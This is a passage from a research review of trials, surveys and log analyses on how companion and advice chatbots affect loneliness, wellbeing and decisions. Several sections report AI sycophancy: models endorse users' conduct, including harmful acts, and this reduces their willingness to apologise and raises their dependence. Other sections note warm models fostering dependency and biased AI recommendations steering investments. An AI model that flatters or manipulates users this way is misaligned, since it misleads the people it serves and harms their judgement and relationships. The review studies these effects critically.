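They estimated that relationship-seeking models multiplied the odds of the dependency pattern by 1.28 compared with relationship-avoiding ones, and that the number needed to harm was 23. These two figures fit together if, for example, 20.5% of people show the pattern without the exposure and 24.8% show it with the exposure:

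1 / (0.248 − 0.205) = 1 / 0.043 ≈ 23.

Out of 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model, between four and five would have shown the pattern anyway, and one more would show it because of the model. The base rate of 20.5% is only illustrative, and the number needed to harm depends heavily on it. If 5% of people showed the pattern without using the model, the same increase in the odds would raise the share to 6.3%, and the number needed to harm would be about 76.

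"Harm" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted. They classified people by the direction of their trends, so someone whose liking fell slightly while their sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone who became miserable without the chatbot. Comparing the chatbot versions is still informative, because small random drifts should be equally common in both groups. However, the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase and so reaches significance more easily. An earlier version of the paper also gave the number as 20. The result is evidence that warmth shifts some people towards wanting a chatbot more while enjoying it less, but it doesn't show how many become addicted.

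### Emotional and social health after a month

Kirk and colleagues found no sign in people's health scores that they benefited from the warmer models. Such a benefit might have made the growing attachment healthy, as it is in many friendships. Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and contact with friends and relatives combined). Relationship-seeking models did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation by about 3 points out of 100 more than relationship-avoiding models, but this advantage shrank over the month. The same institute's trial of personal advice, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues' *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), found no improvement in wellbeing either.

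Discussing emotional matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than debating policy did.

The gap could mean that emotional conversations did harm or that policy debates did good. An earlier version of the paper, which put the gap at 0.09, compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. The policy debaters had better emotional health than those people by 0.16 standard deviations, while the people who had discussed their emotions were about the same as them. This comparison is not causal, but it suggests that people who talked about their feelings every day missed out on a benefit and did not end up worse off than before. It is unclear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health, though it may have distracted people from their troubles.

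Participants who already used AI heavily reported 11 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who had rarely or never used it, and were 20 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Participants with poorer social health found the AI less engaging but were more interested in future companionship from it. These differences appeared across all versions of the chatbot. The researchers ran 104 tests for whether the combination of warmth and emotional topics affected some kinds of people more than others, and none of the results remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that making a chatbot colder would protect lonely people in particular.

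### Word games, ordinary life and human strangers

Comparing two chatbots can't reveal an effect that both have. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared a chatbot with an activity that involved no AI. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, and checked time-stamped screenshots to make sure they did. The analysis covered the 155 people who completed the study, 78 of whom had used Replika.

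The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with about 1.5 for the players. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had affected their dealings with friends and family, and they mostly thought the effect was good. But their scores on the social health questionnaire were not significantly related to how humanlike they thought it was. They may have noticed something that the questionnaire missed, or people who think of a chatbot as a person may be readier to believe that it has changed their lives. Either could be true, because the researchers did not assign how humanlike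 Replika seemed to each person. Some people who played the word games also attributed a mind to the games.

With about 78 people per group and no adjustment for starting scores, this trial would miss a true difference of 0.25 standard deviations about two-thirds of the time. Replika could therefore still have a modest effect in either direction.

The French trial was about 80 times as large. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that three researchers in CESifo, an economics research network based in Munich, followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. Half held personal conversations with AI chatbots while the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot users enjoyed the conversations, but by the end of the month they reported more loneliness, lower life satisfaction and slightly more depressed feelings than the control group. They also ate more meals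 alone and spent less time in person with friends and family.

This is the best experimental evidence so far for displacement, because the researchers assigned chatbot use and asked participants about time with other people. Osmonbekov reports the direction of the effects but not their size. With about 6,200 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations, so the harm could be real but too small for most people to notice.

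The reason is also uncertain. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggests that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, which leaves people less inclined to go out or call someone. If so, writing about their problems in a diary every day might have had the same effect, and comparison with a control group that did nothing special can't rule that out. A daily task also leaves people a little less time for everything else.

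The *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) also included a comparison group, which continued to use AI as usual. Researchers encouraged the other participants to use Copilot, Gemini, Pi or ChatGPT for social and emotional conversations. In the encouraged group, perceived attachment to the AI rose by 33 percentage points, and people became more comfortable asking it for help with stress and personal problems. Chatbots with no special steering can therefore produce considerable attachment, though the researchers call their findings exploratory. Greater comfort in asking AI for help could be good or bad for someone.

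Two sets of experiments compared chatbots with human strangers and reached different conclusions. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another first-year student picked at random, chat with an AI that the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or write a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that texting a person reduced loneliness by around 9%.

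De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion for 15 minutes relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube or doing nothing. In a week-long study, people rated their loneliness before and after talking to the chatbot each day. Their ratings fell by an average of 7.6 points from a starting level of 36.6, or about a fifth.

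That relief did not build up from one session to the next. Loneliness declined gradually over the week, but it also declined in the control group, which had no chatbot. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the study's daily check-ins caring. Asking the same question just before and after a conversation may exaggerate the benefit, since participants can guess what answer the researchers hope for.

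These findings are compatible, because a stranger who talks to someone for 15 minutes and then disappears offers little that a chatbot can't, whereas a fellow student who texts them every day for two weeks could become a friend or introduce them to other people. In his review of this research, De Freitas notes that the students in the human group had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it's unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Either could have favoured the human partner. But removing the meeting would make the comparison less like real life as well as fairer to the chatbot, since human partners can meet in person.

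### Apps built for mental health and wellbeing

The clearest benefits come from products designed to improve mental health. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth College team built to deliver treatment. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use the app for four weeks or join a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list.

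Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives the most quoted figure, an average 51% fall in symptoms among Therabot users with depression. This measures the change from the start of the trial, not the difference from the waiting-list group. People often seek help when they feel at their worst, and many then improve somewhat without treatment, so the whole 51% can't be credited to Therabot. Comparison with a waiting list also can't show how much of the remaining benefit came from the app's methods and how much from having something to try. The researchers don't extend the result to ordinary companions, which they say developers have neither trained nor evaluated for treating clinical symptoms.

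Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, studied people who were mostly not ill. For six weeks, they gave 486 students at three US colleges either an app called Flourish or a place on a waiting list. A chatbot in the app asks users how they feel, talks it over with them and then suggests an activity, such as a breathing exercise, a walk or complimenting someone. Students used the app for roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week.

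By the sixth week, app users reported more positive emotions than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their sense of belonging and resilience also improved. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, slightly faster among app users. The app had no significant effect on negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress. Six of about a dozen main outcomes improved significantly. If the app did nothing, fewer than one such result would be expected by chance. However, answers to related questionnaires tend to be correlated, so the six results are not independent.

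Two of the authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third, De Freitas, advises it and owns shares in it. The researchers disclose these ties, and those who recruited the students and collected the data had none. Independent replication would still be especially valuable. The app also tells people to do things with other people, so its effect on loneliness may come more from the compliments and conversations they shared with them than from talking with the chatbot.

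### Why the trials disagree

The table lists the trials that measured loneliness, mood or symptoms, starting with the comparisons that come closest to testing whether a person is better off without the chatbot.

| Trial | Compared with | Length | Result for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trial, reported by Osmonbekov | Ordinary life | 28 days | Lonelier and less satisfied with life |
| Heinz and colleagues | Waiting list | 4 weeks | Fewer clinical symptoms |
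| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | 6 weeks | More positive emotion, slightly less lonely |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | 21 days | No detectable difference in loneliness |
| Li and colleagues | Journal or human peer | 2 weeks | Same as journal, lonelier than with peer |
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | Stranger, YouTube or nothing | 15 minutes | Relief similar to that from a stranger |
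| Fang and colleagues | Other chatbot modes and topics | 4 weeks | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Colder chatbots, policy debates | 4 weeks | No effect of warmth, slight cost of emotional topics |

The trials disagree partly because their comparison groups differ. Fang and colleagues compared voice with text, and could have found no difference even if both made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been, so their result doesn't contradict the French one. The null result for Replika doesn't contradict it either, because a trial of 155 people would have been very unlikely to detect a harm of 0.05 or 0.1 standard deviations.

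Studies appear to conflict over whether AI companions relieve loneliness because they measure relief over different periods. People asked straight after a conversation may report relief that is gone by the next morning, while people asked about the past few weeks may report no effect, or harm if they have also stayed in more often. Kirk and colleagues found part of this pattern in a single trial, where warm models improved people's mood after conversations but not their health over the month.

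Neither point explains why the mental health apps did well against a waiting list while general conversation did badly against ordinary life, since those comparisons are similar and both lasted about a month or more. The most likely reason is the difference between the products. Therabot's developers built it around treatment methods, and Flourish sends users off to do something else, while the French participants had personal conversations with no such purpose. The participants also differed. Patients with depression have more room to improve than the average adult, and people who sign up for help may expect to feel better. A trial that randomly assigned similar people to a therapeutic app, an ordinary companion or no chatbot would separate these explanations, but nobody has run one yet.

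The trials also differ from ordinary companion use. Most participants talked to a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day because researchers had asked them to, and 72% of those in the trial by Fang and colleagues had never used a companion app. People who seek out a companion often choose its character, return to it for months and talk for much longer. Researchers could study something closer to this use by recruiting people who already spend hours a day with a companion and paying a random half of them to cut down.

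## Experiments on personal advice and flattery

An AI adviser can change what people do after a conversation as well as how they feel. A man who asks a chatbot about his job might feel no different that evening but resign a week later. Experiments on advice therefore need to measure whether people acted on it and whether doing so left them better off.

### A trial of everyday advice

The UK AI Security Institute's trial was designed to do both. In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults, broadly representative of the population, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Before the conversation, participants completed questionnaires on mood and wellbeing, chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often felt tired or had struggled to find the right job. They repeated the questionnaires straight after the conversation and again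 two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed the advice. About 95% completed the follow-up.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups received advice on the area they had chosen, from versions of GPT-4o whose instructions differed in three ways:

- Safety: some versions had a brief instruction to keep the user safe, while others had a long list of rules, such as giving only evidence-based advice and referring people to an expert where necessary.
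- Actionability: some versions gave specific steps that the person could take, while others could give any advice, as a good friend might.
- Personal details: some versions had the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers, while others did not.

Three factors with two options each gave eight groups. A ninth, the control group, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. The model made suggestions to them too, about 0.4 per exchange. The trial therefore compares personal advice with a pleasant chat that included some advice, and can't show how either compares with having no chatbot.

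At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Neither figure measures how many people the chatbot persuaded. A woman who already planned to see her doctor about her headaches could truthfully say she had followed advice to do so. Others may have misremembered, or said yes because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The gap between the groups is also hard to interpret, because the advice groups received more suggestions, and trying a new board game takes less effort than confronting a manager.

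People did not seem to be more cautious when more was at stake. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate the main advice in each conversation on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people who received advice with high or very high stakes followed it, and the rate did not fall detectably as the stakes rose. People who described their problem as very severe were the least likely to follow the advice, but 62% of them still did. The researchers did not assign the stakes, so these comparisons are not causal. Most people also brought fairly low-stakes problems.

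Of the three variations, only personal details reliably changed how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The researchers assigned this variation at random, so the increase is better evidence of influence than the overall rate, although the effect could be close to zero. Commercial chatbots may have much more information about their users than these versions did, and could have a larger effect.

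To measure wellbeing, the researchers combined 90 questionnaire items into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored about 0.09 standard deviations lower than the hobby group. The researchers think that talking about a hobby had briefly lifted people's mood. By the follow-up, the estimated gap was 0.02, and the data were compatible with anything from a disadvantage of 0.07 to an advantage of 0.04. If any advantage came entirely from the three-quarters of people who followed the advice, their average gain over the hobby group would be at most about

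0.04 / 0.756 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations,

which is too small for most people to notice. By the same reasoning, their average loss would be at most about 0.09.

People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better a few weeks later. Personal details also slightly improved wellbeing at the follow-up, though not beyond the level of the hobby group. Some advice may take longer to help, since few people could change careers and settle into a new job within three weeks.

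An average can hide harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted those whose symptoms of depression or anxiety had worsened. This meant crossing the clinical cutoff or scoring at least two points higher on two-question versions of the PHQ or GAD. About 6–8% had worsened in every group, including the hobby group. Some people's symptoms would worsen in any three-week period, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the conversations contributed. The hobby group had only about 250 people, so the trial could easily have missed an increase of two or three percentage points due to personal advice.

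Participants also had protection that ordinary users may lack. A second AI model checked each reply before it appeared and made GPT-4o replace any that it flagged as harmful. After reviewing the flagged replies, the researchers judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one. The longer safety instructions did not detectably change this rate.

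The true rate could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only what the filter had caught. Harm is also difficult to judge, and the professionals who rated examples to train the filter showed only slight to fair agreement with one another. The trial provides some reassurance about one brief, filtered conversation in the general population, but little evidence about people in crisis who consult an unfiltered chatbot every night.

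### Comparisons with human advice

Luettgau and colleagues had no group that received advice from a person. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human advice using 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Their 161 participants worked in jobs such as teaching, counselling, coaching and human resources. Each participant read two posts and rated four replies to each without knowing who had written them. Two of the replies were popular Reddit comments, including the one with the most votes, and the other two came from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

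The raters rated both models' replies above the top Reddit comment on every quality, including warmth and likely effectiveness. The models' lead grew when raters considered which reply would help most over several months. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on nearly every quality except avoiding sycophancy.

But nobody followed the advice, so the ratings measure only how good it looked. Length may have helped the models. For the 25 posts in a second study, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top Reddit comments averaged 113. A model then filled gaps in the human comments while keeping their main message, which nearly tripled their length. Another 49 raters ranked these expanded comments best overall, ahead of similarly improved GPT-4o replies. The models' original advantage may have come more from thoroughness and presentation than from better ideas. The human advice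 also came from Reddit comments rather than from a friend, who could have asked questions, drawn on years of knowing the person and checked on them the following week.

People may prefer a human source even when they like what an AI writes. *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that study participants found health advice more credible from nurses than from AI, though the content of the advice often mattered more than its source.

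### Flattery in personal conflicts

People might also rate advice highly because it takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often chatbots do this and how it affects people. They first tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. When people asked for general advice, the models endorsed their past or planned actions 48% more often than human respondents did.

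The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that all of these posters were, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one poster who had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

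A third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, 47% endorsed it. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 statements, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of the full set. The comparison with Reddit also needs care, because the researchers chose posts on which the human verdict went against the poster, which fixed the human endorsement rate at zero.

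It is also hard to decide which humans to compare a chatbot with. Strangers on Reddit may be blunter than friends. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026), a letter to *Science*, raised questions about the study's methods and interpretation. In their published response, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that any single human baseline is imperfect, but defended using people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They also said it was unclear whether people close to the user would agree with the models more or less often.

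Newer models may flatter people less. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in difficult relationship conversations. Anthropic used its own model as the judge and defined sycophancy differently from Cheng and colleagues, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

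Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to measure the effect on people. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The researchers randomly assigned them a chatbot that endorsed their behaviour or one that disapproved of it.

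After discussing a real conflict, people who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who used the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair the relationship. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

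People rated the quality of the sycophantic advice 9–15% higher, trusted the chatbot 6–9% more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. In one of the imagined conflicts, telling some people that a human had written the reply raised their trust in it but didn't detectably change its influence on their judgement. The side the reply took affected their judgement much more than its tone did, and warmer, more humanlike wording made no detectable difference.

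These experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery, because the other chatbot criticized what people had done. Flattery may have made people more stubborn, or criticism may have made them more apologetic, or both. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

It is also unclear whether fewer apologies are always worse. There was broad agreement that the person was at fault in the imagined conflicts, but the researchers didn't know who was right in the real ones. Someone who always gives in to a controlling partner might be better off apologising less. The researchers also measured intentions within minutes of the conversation, not whether anyone later made up with the other person.

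### Comparisons with neutral advice and no advice

Other experiments in 2026 added some of the missing comparisons. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, created a neutral version of GPT-4o by removing validating language from its replies in a second step. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral version. This suggests that criticism from the disapproving chatbot may explain part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found, although blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise.

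The same team also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults. Participants had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot for the study. The researchers picked topics where flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions afterwards than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice, relative to friends and family.

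This difference of 0.2 standard deviations is a reason for concern about how people come to see their relationships, but it came from an exploratory measure, and other outcomes did not get worse. People with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. The group without a chatbot didn't answer the weekly questions on social satisfaction, so the trial can't show whether sycophantic advice was worse than none.

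The broadest test comparing sycophantic advice with no advice is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). In it, 1,500 people each completed ten economic decision tasks from a set of 30, such as choosing investments or deciding how much money to give a stranger. For each task, people said which way they were leaning, then decided with or without first talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it.

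Despite this flattery, people who leaned in opposite directions made decisions that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without one. Had the flattery entrenched their views, they would have ended up further apart. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The team surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people apart. A version instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but still didn't drive them further apart than having no chatbot.

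Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the result to the chatbot supplying useful facts and counterarguments along with the flattery, and to people allowing for its bias. Their tasks were one-off decisions, mostly about money and policy, where people may have had little pride at stake. People may be less willing to hear that they treated a sister badly. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that sycophantic advice is worse than no advice.

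Users may not always want more flattery. In another experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like some validation but not too much, much as participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues rated moderately warm chatbots most highly. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly argues from earlier research that more agreement doesn't always lead to more trust.

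Noticing flattery may not be enough to resist it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about real conflicts. Some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. It had no detectable effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, but a small benefit remains possible. This is some evidence against the idea that people allow for a chatbot's bias, though they may do so more readily when choosing an investment than when judging their own behaviour.

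### Influence without lasting benefit

The evidence that AI advice influences people is strong, and it comes mainly from experiments rather than from the 75.6% who said they had followed it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people's actual decisions with and without a chatbot and found that the chatbot changed them. Cheng and colleagues varied which side the chatbot took, and this changed how willing people were to apologise.

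The evidence that ordinary advice harms people is much weaker. After two to three weeks, Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in wellbeing between people who had received advice and people who had chatted about hobbies, and any average harm relative to the hobby chat was probably small. The experiments on sycophancy are more concerning, but they mostly measured intentions and attitudes.

The simplest explanation for why people acted on the advice and were no better off is that most of it was sensible but modest. Going to bed earlier or updating a CV is unlikely to change someone's life within three weeks, and many people might have done it anyway. If so, the lack of benefit came from the content of GPT-4o's advice and doesn't show that the advice had little influence on what people did. Better advice could have helped them more, and bad advice could have hurt them.

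In an experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, biased AI recommendations steered people away from the best investment, including people who would otherwise have chosen well (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot with hidden aims could exploit the same willingness to follow advice.

Even if an AI adviser has no hidden aims, its rare mistakes could affect many people. If a million people had conversations like those in the UK trial, but without its filter, about 9,600 would receive at least one potentially harmful reply. If those people followed the harmful advice as often as participants followed advice in general, roughly 7,200 would act on it. People might well reject harmful advice more often than other advice, but the trial couldn't test this because the filter removed the harmful replies it detected before anyone could act on them.

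## Surveys over time and analyses of real conversations

Surveys that question the same users again months later and analyses of real conversations cover longer and heavier use than the trials did. Large collections of conversations can also capture events too rare for a trial to detect. But without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether chatbot use changed people's lives or changes in their lives led them to use a chatbot.

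### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Both surveys included six questions about wellbeing, on topics such as loneliness and life satisfaction. They also measured how large a part chatbots played in people's daily lives (intensity), whether people used chatbots for companionship, and how freely people confided in them.

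People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still use them intensively a year later. They had also become more likely than lighter users to treat chatbots as companions and confide in them, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done so at the start. Some people who start using chatbots for entertainment may therefore come to treat them as companions. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 respondents had stopped using chatbots.

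Chatbot use at the start had no detectable direct link with wellbeing a year later, but there was an indirect link. Heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users at the end, and heavy users at the end reported lower wellbeing than others who had started out equally well. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect effect of −0.03 for intensity, and −0.02 for both companionship and confiding. Someone whose use at the start was one standard deviation above average would score 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing by this route, which is far too little to notice in one person.

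The researchers suspected displacement, so the second survey asked how much time people spent with others in person. More intensive users spent less (an association of −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14 to 0.15). The effect of intensity through in-person contact is therefore about

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that reduced contact explained only part of the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, although they conclude that it was the main explanation. After they adjusted for contact, intensity still had an association of −0.06 with wellbeing, compared with −0.02 through contact. The −0.06 estimate was not statistically significant, but if both estimates are right, contact accounts for about a quarter of the total association.

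A bigger problem is that the researchers measured contact only in the second survey, alongside later chatbot use and wellbeing, so they can't show that anyone's contact fell. Suppose a woman becomes depressed a month before the second survey, stops seeing friends and talks to her chatbot more. She would fit the displacement pattern even if the chatbot had done her no harm.

As a check, the researchers simulated people's chatbot use between the surveys by mixing their first and second answers. The association with wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as they gave more weight to the first answer. This could mean that the link mostly reflected how people were doing around the time of the second survey, or that chatbots had a real effect that soon faded.

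Dropout makes the results even harder to interpret. Nearly 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment platform, so the researchers could not contact them. The people who returned had been lighter users and less happy than those who didn't. Average life satisfaction was 5.0 on a seven-point scale in the first survey and 4.4 in the second, but part of that gap is because unhappier people were more likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for the characteristics that predicted who returned, but this can't fully correct for reasons they didn't measure.

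On its own, this is weak evidence that companions harm people by displacing human contact. It is stronger when combined with the French trial, in which people assigned to use chatbots also spent less time with friends and family.

### Whether loneliness comes first

An earlier survey by the same team suggests that isolation leads some people to companions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users once. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who used them that way had lower wellbeing. But more intensive use overall was associated with higher wellbeing, the opposite of what the team found a year later. The two analyses adjusted for different things, and the later one compared people who had started with the same wellbeing.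 Because the link changed direction between the two analyses, it is a poor basis for a general claim about heavy use.

The same survey gave very different figures for companionship depending on how it was measured. Only 11.8% of users chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 people who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

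To find out whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first, researchers need to survey people about both at least twice. They can then test whether lonely people increase their use more than others, and whether heavy users become lonelier than others who started out equally lonely. Both could be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other. Folk and Dunn ask about both directions in *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* (2026), which Zhang and colleagues list among studies linking companion use with greater loneliness. Zhang and colleagues' own models test only one direction, since they include no path from earlier wellbeing to later chatbot use.

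Even a clear order of events wouldn't rule out a third cause, such as a failing marriage that leads someone first to a chatbot and later to loneliness.

People may also feel cared for and lonely at once. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI socially and sorted them into five groups, from those who treated it as a tool to those with an intimate bond. People with closer bonds reported a much stronger sense of care and belonging, but the groups differed little in loneliness. Companions may satisfy a need in the moment without making up for missing friends. Or the most attached users may have started out lonelier, and their companions reduced their loneliness to the average. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

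### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Old Reddit posts can show what people were like before they found a companion, which surveys of existing users can't. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in a Replika forum, and collected their posts from across Reddit for the year before and the year after they first appeared in such a forum. Software trained on mental health forums then estimated how many of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

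This study is a quasi-experiment, in which researchers imitate a trial by constructing a comparison group afterwards. The researchers first used matching. They used a statistical model to estimate, from people's earlier posts, how likely each person was to become a Replika user, then compared Replika users only with people who had a similar probability. This left 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups of roughly 6,000 people each. One group had posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third had not posted about AI assistants.

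The second method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose lonely posts rose from 1.0% to 1.7% of the total among Replika users, and from 1.0% to 1.2% in a comparison group. The estimated effect would be

(1.7 − 1.0) − (1.2 − 1.0) = 0.5 percentage points.

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups and the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a hard winter. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika.

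The share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users, depending on the comparison group, or about one extra post in 200. The difference for suicidal thoughts was 0.61 to 1.39 points, and language typical of depression also increased. The researchers also report relative differences, which were 63% to 106% for loneliness. These sound far more alarming, presumably because lonely posts are rare to start with.

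Replika may not have caused the increase. The researchers used each person's first post in a Replika forum as the starting point, but that post could come months after the person installed the app, and people may join such a forum because something has gone wrong. The researchers also collected people's entire Reddit histories, so some of the extra posts expressing loneliness may be explanations of why the person wanted a companion.

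The study period may also have affected the results. The researchers searched for posts from January 2023 onwards, and early that year the company behind Replika abruptly removed its erotic roleplay feature, then restored it for some users a month later. Any distress over this would appear only among Replika users, so difference-in-differences would count it as an effect of using the app. The distress would be a real harm, but it would come from the company changing a product people were attached to.

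The team also interviewed 18 companion users, who described comfort and practice in expressing themselves, but also over-reliance and withdrawal from other people. The average change in the posts may therefore combine very different experiences.

### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

Chat logs record what people and chatbots said to each other, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, analysed more than 3 million conversations as part of the project that included the MIT and OpenAI trial. To protect privacy, only a language model read the conversations. It answered set questions about each one, such as whether the user sought support or whether ChatGPT used a pet name. Programs that sort text like this are called classifiers.

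The researchers compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice mode users with "power users", who had ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users' conversations contained more emotional signs of every kind, and more than twice as many of some, including pet names.

Most of the roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English still triggered any given classifier rarely or never, but a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the share of emotional conversations stayed level or fell for most power users and rose for a minority. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in people's lives caused the rise.

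None of these signs is a harm in itself. Someone who asks for support after a funeral triggers the same classifier as someone who can't get through a day without ChatGPT. The results also can't represent ChatGPT users in general, because in a separate sample, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as typed ones.

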